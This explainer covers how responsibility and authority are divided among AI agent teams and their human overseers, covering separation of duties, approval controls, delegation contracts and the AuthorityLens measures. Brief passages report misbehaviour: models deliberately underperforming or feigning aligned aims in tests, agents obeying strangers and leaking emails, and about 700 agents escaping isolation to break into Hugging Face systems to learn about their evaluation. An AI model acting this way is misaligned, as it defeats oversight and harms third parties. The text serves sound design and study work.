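# Dividing responsibility among AI agents: separation of concerns and human oversight hierarchies

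## How people and AI agents divide work and authority

Dividing responsibility among AI agents means giving them different parts of a job and different powers. The practice borrows from office controls that are older than computers. When a bank compensates a client for a mistake, one employee prepares the payment, a colleague approves it, and a manager is responsible for the work of both. If the money goes to the wrong account, the bank can identify who was responsible for each step.

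*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that increasingly hold authority over important resources and decisions, alongside people and other agents with their own powers. When agents prepare and approve payments, a firm may no longer be able to tell who prepared a payment, who approved it and who is responsible for it.

### What makes up an agent team

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The tools are functions the model can call, for example to search the web, edit a file or send a payment. After each call, the model reads the result and picks the next action. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task into parts, assigns them to other agents and assembles the results.

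In *Multiagent*, Nowicki (2026) builds a team of agents that writes sales proposals for a fictional software company. The example comes from the developer documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A coordinator (the orchestrator) receives the profile of a possible customer, a regional healthcare system with about 8,500 employees that might buy 600 seats. It sends the industry and size to a researcher agent, which searches the web for what such organisations care about. It sends the seat count to a pricing agent, which works out two or three offers from a sheet of rules. After the researcher reports back, another agent picks the two most relevant of seven customer stories. The coordinator then asks an advisor model to check the plan before writing a two-page proposal.

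All four agents run on the same model. A role prompt (a paragraph or so of instructions) and a list of tools make one agent a researcher and another a pricer. Nowicki describes the advisor as a stronger model, although the code's default settings specify the same model. Each agent keeps its own conversation history, so information passes between them only through messages and shared files.

Other teams have a looser structure. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead agent writes a list of tasks. Its teammates claim tasks from the list when they are free, and they message one another directly. They cannot claim a task that depends on unfinished work.

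Nowicki divides the job among several agents partly because of the volume of text. A real library of customer stories would run to hundreds of files, and having a specialist read them keeps all that text out of the coordinator's history. Another reason is to limit access, because the pricing agent should not be able to take a competitor's price from the web. Making a system manageable and restricting what its parts can do are different aims with separate histories.

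### Separation of concerns and separation of duties

Separation of concerns means dividing a system into parts that each handle one matter and that people can understand and change separately. Dijkstra (1974), in *On the role of scientific thought*, used the phrase for a way of thinking in which a programmer can study a program's correctness one day and its efficiency another, knowing that both matter. Dijkstra thought the separation was never perfect but called it "the only available technique for effective ordering of one's thoughts".

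Two years earlier, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) had asked how programmers should divide a program into modules. Parnas divided a small program that produces an alphabetical index from lines of text in two ways. In one version, the modules followed the steps of the processing, as in a flowchart. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how the computer stores the lines. Both versions work, but if a programmer changes how the computer stores the lines, every module of the flowchart version has to change, compared with only one module of the other.

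Parnas described a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", but it resembles a job in a firm only in a limited sense. The division exists in the descriptions that programmers read and change, and it need not restrict what the running program can do. Parnas pointed out that the two versions could conceivably be identical once assembled into the form the machine runs.

Separation of duties requires two or more parties for a sensitive act, so that none can complete it alone. Hellenistic Egypt had one set of officials to collect taxes and another to supervise them. Accountants follow the rule when they ask for two signatures on a cheque, and banks call it "maker and checker". The rule can apply to each transaction instead of to the whole job. For example, a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, provided the clerk never issues a cheque against a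 voucher he or she prepared.

The rule entered computer security in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles. One of them, "separation of privilege", is to use a lock that needs two keys, held by separate programs, organisations or individuals, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the command. In 1987, Clark and Wilson built the accountants' rule into a security model for commercial computing, which Chen and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their own work.

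Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed "least privilege", under which every program and user has only the permissions that the job requires. Keeping the pricing agent off the web is an example. Least privilege limits what one party can do alone, but it does not involve a second party.

### One without the other

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with three versions of a bank. In the first and simplest, a case handler has no access to payments, so the system cannot compensate the client. In the second, which is more powerful, the case handler can pay the client directly. In the third, the case handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one, so compensating the client requires both. A person or an AI agent can fill either role.

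Suppose that, in the version where the case handler can pay directly, the bank adds a reviewer agent, which checks another agent's work or approves its actions. The bank prompts the reviewer to check every payment and the case handler to wait for the result. This separates their concerns, because the bank can rewrite the reviewer's checklist without changing the case handler. It doesn't separate their duties, because the case handler can still pay without waiting. To separate those, the bank has to remove the case handler's direct access to payments. Chen and colleagues based a measure of separation on this point, counting how many parties must act together. Duties can also be separate when concerns are not, as when two clerks with the same job countersign each other's cheques.

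Agent teams like those that laboratories document today tend to have separate concerns by default, but separate duties only if someone adds them. A sample team in Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* has an engineering lead, a code reviewer and a test writer, each with its own prompt. The lead has instructions to delegate code review to the reviewer, but nothing in the three definitions requires the reviewer to agree before the code is changed. All the agents in a session also share one sandbox (the closed-off computing environment in which they run), one file system and one store of credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned about this kind of sharing, because any mechanism that several users depend on could pass information between them.

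Even in a team designed for least privilege, an agent's settings can give it more access than described. Nowicki writes that the pricing agent cannot look up a competitor's price because it has only the rules file. But the code gives that agent Anthropic's standard toolset with nothing disabled, and another Anthropic example explicitly disables web search in the same toolset. So the pricing agent could apparently search the web, and only its prompt directs it to the rules.

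### Where the person stands

Most designs give a person authority over the agents. When a person must approve, or can stop, what a system does, the arrangement is usually called "human in the loop." Firms also rely on people to review the work afterwards, which is a weaker safeguard because it may then be too late to stop a mistake.

A person has the most control when an agent must get approval before it acts. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a coding agent that runs without network access by default. On the user's computer, the operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. If no one is available to ask, the action fails and the error goes to the parent workflow. In a Claude Code team, all teammates' permission requests go to the person at the lead session. Anthropic does not let a teammate consent on that person's behalf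 or get around a refusal by passing the action to another teammate. At the bank, the manager would see each payment and approve or reject it.

An approval step doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the plan, though. A Claude Code teammate can draft a plan and send it to the lead for approval, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The person still gets the permission requests for the edits and commands that follow. In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, a user can tell an agent to describe its plan and wait for a go-ahead before it starts a large run of other agents, but Anthropic says that nothing enforces this instruction.

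A person can also let the agents work and keep the power to stop them. Users of Claude Code can open a teammate's transcript and interrupt or stop the teammate with a keystroke. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a similar way for Codex users to steer or stop a running agent. However, a shutdown request can come too late to prevent an action. When the lead asks a Claude Code teammate to shut down, the teammate first finishes its current request or tool call, so a payment already in progress would still go through.

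Reviewing agents' work afterwards requires records. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* advertises a console in which the user can trace which agent did what, in what order and why. A bank's auditors similarly want an audit trail to show who initiated a transaction, when, and which records it changed. The trail cannot reverse a payment, but without it the bank could not establish who did what.

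Firms move between these arrangements, often for convenience. Anthropic suggests that users who find permission requests tiresome approve common operations in advance, which in effect replaces approval with supervision for those operations. A user's settings can also carry over to other agents. If a user switches off permission checks for the lead of a Claude Code team, all its teammates start without them. OpenAI likewise applies the user's current approval settings to each new agent, even when the file defining the agent's role has different defaults. In a delegation chain, where a person or agent hands a task to an agent that hands part of it to another, relaxing one setting at the top can therefore reduce the checks on every agent below.

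### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In the version where the case handler requests payments and the payment reviewer approves them, a human manager could supervise the bank's two agents without approving each payment. The case handler might confuse two clients with the same surname and request payment to the wrong one. The payment reviewer finds the amount within the limit and approves it. The manager learns of the error when the right client complains. The question "Who is responsible?" can then mean four things.

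Responsibility can mean having a task or outcome that is one's own to take care of. The case handler had to get the request right, the payment reviewer had to check it, and the manager had to see that the unit worked. This kind of responsibility can pass from one party to another. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), someone who delegates a task in the traditional way also hands over responsibility for carrying it out, and expects some sign that the other party accepts it. Pressing a factory's start button transfers no such responsibility. An agent that receives a prompt falls between these cases, because it takes on a specific function, as an employee would, but it is debatable whether it accepts any responsibility.

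Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The manager is accountable because a bonus or a job is at stake. The agents can produce an explanation, but it is hard to say what the bank could do to them that would count as a consequence. In computer security, the word has a weaker meaning. Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" for the entity that receives permissions from a system, and described it as the "unit of accountability". A log entry showing that the payment reviewer approved the transfer is enough for accountability in this sense. Chen and colleagues use "principal" for any person or agent whose permission or action can help bring about an outcome. "Authority holder" is a clearer name for such a person or agent, because in law and economics the principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts. Here the bank is the principal, and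 both agents are authority holders.

The bank is liable in this case, meaning it has a legal duty to pay for or repair the harm. It still owes the right client the money, whether or not anyone on its staff did anything wrong.

Moral responsibility, which is being a fit target of praise or blame, is the hardest to place. The manager never saw the payment, and critics of automation call a manager who takes the blame without having had real control a "moral crumple zone". The people who wrote the payment reviewer's prompt and forgot to have it compare account numbers may be better candidates. Human employees in the two lower roles would mostly carry the task, the duty to explain and a fair share of any blame. When agents fill those roles, they do the task, but accountability and perhaps blame have to fall on someone else.

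There are four main positions on what a firm should do about this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that firms run agent teams like organisations, so that each handover passes on authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. A second position, based on work by Chen and colleagues, is that firms should separate agents by what the system permits each of them to do, regardless of their job descriptions. A third, more sceptical position is that roles restrain people because people have reputations to lose and judgement of their own, and that agents, often copies of a single model, lack both. The fourth is that only people and firms can bear responsibility, so any division of work among agents has to end with a person or a firm.

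## The case for running agent teams like organisations

Companies get dependable work from people who forget things, misread instructions and sometimes put their own interests first. They do this by dividing the work, having one employee check another's work, limiting what each can approve and auditing the results. Supporters of running agent teams the same way argue that firms should start with these methods because no other way of managing fallible workers has been tested as much.

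*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) takes this argument furthest. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has mostly tried to make each model trustworthy. Waites argues that human institutions long ago gave up on perfecting individuals and instead use structure to compensate for limited attention and conflicting interests. Structure can also limit the damage from a failure. Waites retells the economist Herbert Simon's parable of two craftsmen who build watches of a thousand parts. One adds the parts in a single sequence and has to start again after every interruption. The other builds units of ten parts and then joins them, so an interruption spoils only the unit in hand. Even if interruptions are fairly rare, the second craftsman works about four thousand times faster.

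Software can enforce some of this structure more strictly than a firm can. A bank that separates its advisers from its traders relies on both groups to keep quiet, whereas an agent without access to a file cannot read it, whatever its instructions. Waites built a writing system on this principle. One agent drafts a text, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent judged 52% of the drafts it reviewed to be fabricated. On one impossible assignment, the system moved over five rounds from inventing content to refusing and suggesting alternatives, although nobody had instructed it to refuse. Waites presents these results as observations from a working system, without a comparison, so they don't show whether the separate roles helped or a single agent would have done as well with the same number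 of revisions.

### Drexler's open agency model

Eric Drexler of the University of Oxford had already proposed a similar idea in AI safety research in 2023, called the "open agency model". People state a goal in a prompt, several generative models propose plans, and other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a schedule and a budget, while others monitor the results. By contrast, the usual picture of advanced AI at the time was a single powerful agent that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out.

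At the bank, one model might draft three ways to compensate a client. Other models would check each option against the bank's policy and estimate its cost. The manager would pick one, and an agent with a budget of exactly that option's estimated cost would make the payment.

Drexler's model describes roles, and a very capable system could fill any of them, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The safety is supposed to come from how the roles are arranged. One component has to act on a plan that another wrote, so the plan must be written in a form that people can usually read too. They can then reject a plan that is poorly explained. Sceptics objected that a system divided like this would either be too weak to matter or include a part so capable that the alignment problem returned inside it. Defenders answered that the argument depended on it being hard for separate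 systems to conspire under conditions that designers can easily create, not on limiting intelligence.

One of Drexler's premises in 2023 was that large language models "are not agents that seek goals", but laboratories now train and sell them as agents. The model that plans a bank's payment may therefore be the same kind of agent as the one that makes the payment, or even the same model. In a later article on "role architectures", Drexler argued that language models can readily play many roles, as they do in Anthropic's sample teams. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists questions that Drexler's recent work leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents.

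### What a delegator hands over

Drexler described roles but said little about how work should pass from one to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind published in February 2026, focuses on that handover. It distinguishes delegating a task from merely splitting it up. Its definition of delegation includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear roles and limits, a clear statement of intent, and ways for the parties to establish trust. Either party can be a person or an AI agent, so an agent can assign work to a person.

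Suppose the bank's manager asks the case handler to settle a complaint. The case handler receives the authority to look up the client and request a payment. It is also responsible for getting the request right and must answer for the result. The manager also has to explain the purpose, because an agent told only to close the complaint might offer money to a client who just wanted a correction.

Accountability needs consequences, and Tomašev and colleagues propose some that could apply to an agent. The agent would build a record that others consult before assigning it work. It might also have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if the work failed, and a sudden fall in its reputation would automatically cancel its permissions. These penalties assume that agents, or the firms that run them, will change their behaviour to avoid a loss.

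### Problems that organisations have met before

Tomašev and colleagues draw on several accounts of how delegation goes wrong among people, including the principal-agent problem from economics, in which the party doing the work has different motives from the person who delegated it and may withhold information. For example, a bank clerk might approve a doubtful claim to go home on time. The researchers think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but training can still reward the wrong thing. If developers train an AI case handler to close as many complaints as possible, it may learn to pay everyone who complains. The researchers also cite controlled tests in which models deliberately underperformed or pretended to share their developers' aims. They expect the problem to change once agents with different owners deal with one another.

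Delegation can also fail when everyone wants the same thing, because of an authority gradient, a gap in rank, experience or ability wide enough to hinder communication. The term comes from aviation, where the best-known case is the Tenerife disaster of 1977. A KLM captain began to take off while another aircraft was still on the runway, and 583 people died. According to *Crew resource management in the ICU*, the steep gradient in the cockpit prevented the crew from challenging the captain, and two years later a NASA-sponsored workshop developed a training course for crews. Hospitals have the same problem. *Conflict in intensive care units* reports that 71% of trainees were willing to raise a safety threat with a senior doctor, but only 20% were willing to raise unprofessional behaviour. The seniors' conduct matters a great deal, and people can apparently be trained to challenge them.

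A capable orchestrator may overestimate what another agent knows and send it too little information. In one case in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator delegated some coding without passing on the name of the input field, so the resulting program looked under other names and never read the contract it was supposed to review. The agent receiving a bad request may also accept it, because models tend to follow instructions and to please whoever gives them. An agent reviewing payments might notice that an account looks wrong and approve the payment anyway because the orchestrator marked it urgent. Crew training helps people who are afraid of a reprimand, but it isn't clear that a similar remedy would work on an agent that defers for another reason.

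Orchestrators can also be too trusting. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examined cases where one subagent gave risky advice and another contradicted it. Depending on the system, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in 48% to 100% of these cases, often because of the identity the first subagent displayed. Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to match their trust to a worker's real abilities, which these orchestrators failed to do.

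In the 1930s Chester Barnard, the president of a telephone company, described a "zone of indifference", the range of orders an employee carries out without question. He thought it was narrow for people who barely found the job worth having. Safety training and system instructions set the limits of an AI agent's zone, and the agent complies with anything that doesn't trigger a refusal. This zone can be very wide. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people other than their owners, and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files.

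In a long delegation chain, each agent can pass on a slightly wrong instruction because nothing in it is forbidden. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous, and to question it or ask a person. They call this "cognitive friction". At the bank, if a payment request could refer to either of two clients with the same surname, the payment reviewer should stop, even if the amount is within the limit.

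All this checking costs money. Economists explain why firms exist partly by transaction costs, including those of negotiating with outsiders and monitoring their work. An agent that refunds a small fee needs little monitoring, but monitoring one that handles a large disputed claim might cost so much that a human employee would be cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues also expect a lower limit below which tasks are so short and safe that an agent should just do them.

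The right structure depends on the task, as contingency theory holds for human organisations. Of the ideas borrowed from those organisations, this one has the best support from experiments on agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. A team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily. On a planning task in which each step depends on earlier ones, a team of agents working independently did 70% worse than a single agent. The paper's statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. The study measured success at tasks, so its results help a firm arrange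 a team but not decide who should answer for the team's work.

### From complaint to payment

Tomašev and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure that starts with "contract-first decomposition". A delegator may hand over a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part matches an available check, such as an automated test. The job is therefore divided according to what someone can verify, whereas Parnas divided a program according to which decisions might change.

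"Compensate the client fairly" would fail this test. The orchestrator could split it into finding the client's account, confirming that the bank charged a fee by mistake, calculating the refund and sending the money. A program can check the account number against the complaint, the fee against the price list and the refund by arithmetic. But if the bank also wants to pay something for the client's distress, splitting the task further won't produce a correct figure. Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to set the standard for tasks this subjective.

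The checks also need information that the agent under review didn't supply. Suppose the case handler opens the file of another client with the same surname. Comparing the payment request with that file would reveal no error, but comparing it with the original complaint would. Even if every part passes its check, the overall result can still be wrong, for example if another team has already refunded the fee.

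The delegator then assigns each part with a written role and limits. The specification covers the resources an agent may use, how often it must report and what proof of ability it needs. It also sets how much freedom the agent has, from following strict instructions to setting its own sub-goals. The bank might let the case handler read client records and request up to £500, but not change account details or pass the case on. If it could pass the case on, its permissions would have to narrow at the handover. Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets in which agents bid for such work under contracts that protect both sides. A bank with two agents of its own has little use for a market, though it might hire another firm's agent to trace a payment abroad.

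In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested whether writing out the terms of a task improves coding agents' work. The agents did ten small programming tasks over 64 runs. In some runs, they received an ordinary request, like a colleague's bug report. In others, they received a contract listing the objective, permitted files and commands, forbidden actions and required evidence. Every run passed the hidden tests and stayed within its limits, so the contracts had no room to improve either result.

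The contracts did make the work easier to review. Reviewers' scores for the evidence rose from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5, and agents stated the known limitations of their work in 80% of the runs with a contract and in none of the runs without one. With contracts, the agents also used 13% more tokens (the units of text that models process) and took 38% longer. The reviewers were themselves language models from the same family as the agents, and Schmalbach considers repeating the study with human reviewers the most important next step. The bank could easily apply this by listing the evidence that a payment request must contain, because agents rarely provide it unprompted.

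The parties also agree on monitoring before the work starts. The bank can check only the outcome, or it can follow the process as well, which costs more. For a £20 refund, it may be enough to confirm overnight that the right client received the money. For a payment of £5,000, the bank might want to follow every step, although an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match what the model computed. Some checks of the process don't need a model. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes software that turns rules about the order of tool calls into a simple automaton, which checks each call as the agent makes it. The bank could use such a rule to block any payment request until the account check succeeds. On four benchmarks, the software was competitive with guards based on language models and took far less time per check. Its developers have not yet extended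 the method to teams that divide a contract among several agents.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the response depends on whether anyone can undo the act. When a draft letter to the client fails its check, the orchestrator can give the job to another agent. When a failure involves something both irreversible and important, such as a payment to another bank would usually be, the system has to stop or ask a person. The bank could make more of its payments reversible by holding them for an hour before release.

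In *AI & Humans* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders recommend a stricter rule for customer service. They would let agents collect information and suggest common solutions, but have people offer any accommodation, especially one with legal or financial consequences. Under this rule, the manager would decide even on a £20 refund. Tomašev and colleagues would require some form of verification for every financial transaction, but would probably let an agent handle the refund, because people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking.

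### Evidence and reservations

Tomašev and colleagues report no experiment. They describe their suggested changes to agent communication protocols as illustrative, not comprehensive or definitive. They accept that technical rules cannot resolve all the ethical problems. Thorough checks cost money, so agents that compete on price have a reason to skip them, and safety could become "a luxury good". People who handle only the exceptions may lose the skill to judge them. The researchers suggest that firms occasionally give people work that an agent could do, to keep them in practice.

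Others have begun to build parts of such a system. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) adds delegation contracts to a protocol for agents, on the grounds that existing protocols do not adequately express limits on authority. A contract adds about 50% to the length of the message that assigns a task, and software can check it in less than a millionth of a second. This overhead is no obstacle, but the check covers only deadlines and budgets, not whether the work is right. *SearchSwarm* (2026) treats delegation as a skill that developers can train into a model, including when to delegate and what background to pass on.

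Schneier and Sanders draw on practical experience, noting that Anthropic's account of its research system, in which a lead agent directs many others, resembles a manual for managers. Anthropic recommends giving each agent a clear objective, a format for the result, guidance on tools and boundaries. But it also attributes 80% of the differences in performance to the amount of computing the systems use, so some of the benefit of delegation may come simply from using more computing power.

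Agents can also organise themselves in ways that nobody planned. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided tasks among themselves. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. The incident supports the view that training individual models is not enough and that a team's structure matters. It also shows that agents may not follow their team's formal structure, as sociologists have long observed in human organisations.

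Törnberg favours the institutional approach and derives seven principles from research on human institutions, including authority that others can contest and a separation between producing work and evaluating it. But Törnberg warns that these principles may not work for agents, because operators can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, and agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. Törnberg therefore proposes placing matched populations of agents under different rules and comparing what they do. An early example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents that applies five of the seven principles.

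## The case for separating agents by permissions instead of job descriptions

Running agents like an organisation works only as far as the agents keep to their roles. The bank's prompt may tell the case handler to wait for approval, and the case handler may usually do so, but supporters of the second position don't want the bank's money to depend on its compliance. They treat a role written in a prompt as a request, and argue that authority is divided only when software outside the model enforces the limits.

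Developers of coding agents already work this way to some extent. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do, but not what the software around it allows. If a user denies the model a whole tool, the software hides that tool from the model. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same idea in recent research under several names, including virtualization and privilege separation. This survey shares several authors with *AuthorityLens*, so it is not independent support for that paper. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), most work on agents now enforces least privilege outside the model.

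### How well prompts restrain agents

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the independent researcher Qishuai Jing gave three models the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then had each model judge 150 cases five times. Together the models let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and let through every dangerous operation. The other two sometimes required confirmation even for ordinary deletions in the user's own workspace. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, even at the setting meant to make output most predictable. Jing concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism". The models judged prepared cases, so the figures don't show how often an agent at work would do harm.

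Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether eleven models would choose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one was enough. Most did so at a noticeable rate, and more often after a tool had failed. If the bank's payment system timed out, a case handler with broader access to accounts might use that access instead.

### How AuthorityLens measures authority

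The bank needs to know how its permissions divide authority among its agents. A list of settings doesn't reliably show this, because an agent that cannot do something with one tool may be able to do it with another. Chen and colleagues therefore start with a list of outcomes, each with a target, starting conditions and a test for completion. At the bank, one outcome is that compensation reaches the client's account. Requesting and approving the payment are only steps toward that outcome.

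For each outcome, Chen and colleagues ask which groups of authority holders could bring it about on their own. They call such a group a "minimal sufficient coalition" if it needs every one of its members to do so. When a payment needs both the case handler and the payment reviewer, those two form a minimal sufficient coalition. If the manager joins them, the group can still make the payment, but it is no longer minimal because the other two don't need the manager.

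Three measures follow from these coalitions. *System Authority* is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can achieve at all:

$$v = \frac{\text{achievable outcomes}}{\text{all outcomes on the list}}$$

*Authority Separation* is the number of parties that must act together, averaged over the achievable outcomes. If $m(x)$ is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome $x$, then

$$\bar{m} = \frac{\text{sum of } m(x) \text{ over the achievable outcomes}}{\text{achievable outcomes}}$$

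*Principal Authority* is the amount of authority that one party, $p$, holds. For each outcome, $d(p,x)$ is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes $p$. The party scores 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it cannot contribute. Its authority is the average over all $n$ outcomes on the list:

$$a(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{d(p,x)}$$

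Suppose the bank lists only two outcomes, reading the client's record and compensating the client, and the case handler can always read the record alone. The three payment designs then score as follows.

| Design | System Authority | Authority Separation | Case handler's authority | Payment reviewer's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment access | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sole access (case handler pays) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
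| Joint access (both must act) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Giving the case handler sole access doubles what the system can do. Joint access provides the same increase, but an outcome then needs 1.5 parties on average, and the case handler has a quarter less authority than with sole access.

Agents start and stop while a system runs, so the same settings can produce many situations. Chen and colleagues count the smallest coalition that succeeds in any of them. The measures don't account for how often a situation occurs, so if the case handler could pay alone whenever the reviewer was offline, the bank would score as a sole-access design even if this happened only once a year.

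The parties' scores do not have to add up to 1. Older measures from game theory, such as the Shapley value, divide a fixed amount of power among the members of a group. Suppose one employee can approve a payment alone, and two others can approve it only together. The Shapley value gives the first employee 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Chen and colleagues give the first employee 1 and the others 1/2 each, because the pair's ability to act does not reduce the power of the employee who can act alone.

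### What Chen and colleagues found in three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied these measures to the coding agents OpenAI Codex, Google Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Their list has 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deploying an application. They examined 13 configurations by reading the products' source code and running experiments in simulated environments.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | Need one party | Need two | Need three | Authority Separation |
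|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user or reviewer agent approves (two configurations) | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build and Plan (two configurations) | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
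| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

Codex users can approve requests themselves or have a reviewer agent do it. They can also choose Full Access, which OpenAI defines as running without the sandbox's limits and without approval prompts. The name suggests that the agent can then do much more, but it gains only two outcomes, one of which is changing a password. The larger change is in who has to take part. In the approval modes, 279 of the 597 achievable outcomes need two parties, the agent and whoever approves. In Full Access, none does. When the user approves, the agent gets full credit for the 318 outcomes it can achieve alone and half credit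 for the other 279:

$$\frac{318 + 279/2}{599} = 0.764$$

In Full Access, its score is 1. The user scores 0.233 as approver, while the reviewer agent scores 0.457 in the same position because it can also achieve 134 outcomes by itself, 104 of them by reading information. A bank that wants its payment reviewer only to approve payments would need to check for extra powers like these.

OpenCode has separate modes for building and planning software. In planning mode, the main agent loses its ordinary file-editing tool but can still run commands and delegate work to other agents. Both modes can therefore achieve the same 537 outcomes, and a single party is enough for each outcome, so the modes have the same authority despite their different workflows. By contrast, Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, which cuts the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

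Gemini CLI also has an optional reviewer, a model that must approve an action in addition to any confirmation from the user. In the default mode, turning on the reviewer raises the average number of required parties from 1.857 to 2.837 without changing which outcomes are achievable. Most outcomes then require the agent, the user and the reviewer.

### Second holders and second signatures

The bank might add a second case handler for busy days and give it the same direct access to payments. Either agent could then pay a client without the other, which Chen and colleagues call "authority replication". If the bank instead adds a reviewer that must approve each payment, it separates authority. Both designs have two agents, but for a payment the two case handlers score 1 each, while the case handler and the reviewer score 1/2 each.

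Coding agents often give their helpers the same authority they have. Helpers started by a Codex agent inherit its permissions, so each has the same score as the original, however many there are. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking through a codebase, but it can achieve all 537 listed outcomes alone, as the main agent can. Gemini CLI restricts some of its helpers more. Its Investigator can only read and scores at most 0.115, and its help agent can't achieve any of the outcomes.

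Separation lowers the original agent's score. In Gemini's Yolo mode, which almost never asks the user, the agent scores 0.916. With the reviewer switched on, the agent scores 0.468 and the reviewer 0.450. Chen and colleagues write, "More agents do not by themselves mean more checks". A dozen agents listed as specialists on an organisation chart may therefore each be able to do everything.

### Narrowing permissions at each handover

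One way to limit replication is to let permissions only shrink as work passes down a delegation chain. Under the rule in *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent can delegate only for the same purpose or a narrower one, and cannot add data, operations or destinations. It must also allow fewer further handovers than it was allowed, so the chain eventually ends. In the paper's example, an orchestrator may summarise confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems. It hands the formatting to another agent, which may send text only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software rejects the handover before the formatting agent receives anything.

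At the bank, the case handler might have permission to read the records of clients with open complaints, request payments of up to £500 and delegate once. It asks a drafting agent to write the apology. The drafting agent can read one client's record and save a draft, but it cannot request a payment or delegate further. If the case handler tried to give the drafting agent a £1,000 limit, or access to clients without complaints, the software would block it.

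*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that under a rule like this, no agent in the chain can end up with more authority than the original grant gave. Each handover passes on a subset of the permissions and all of the obligations, so no agent receives more authority than the one before it. The proof assumes that software checks every handover, using a credential that lists the exact powers and not just the name of a role.

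A delegation system needs to narrow permissions at each step as well as record who delegated to whom. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that established standards for online authorization can keep this record but do not compute the smaller permissions. *AGENTCAP* (2026) does both. The delegating agent signs each handover, and the software checks every link back to the original grant. If the bank withdrew the case handler's permission, the drafting agent's permission would fail that check.

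Checking each handover takes little computing time, about 0.22 milliseconds in one implementation that *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites. Agents from different firms still lack a shared vocabulary for the powers they pass on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also cautions that narrowing is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a consensus.

Narrowing, like least privilege in general, doesn't add a second party. A helper could have the same payment limit as the case handler and still satisfy the rule, as long as it could delegate less.

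### Good behaviour and structural isolation

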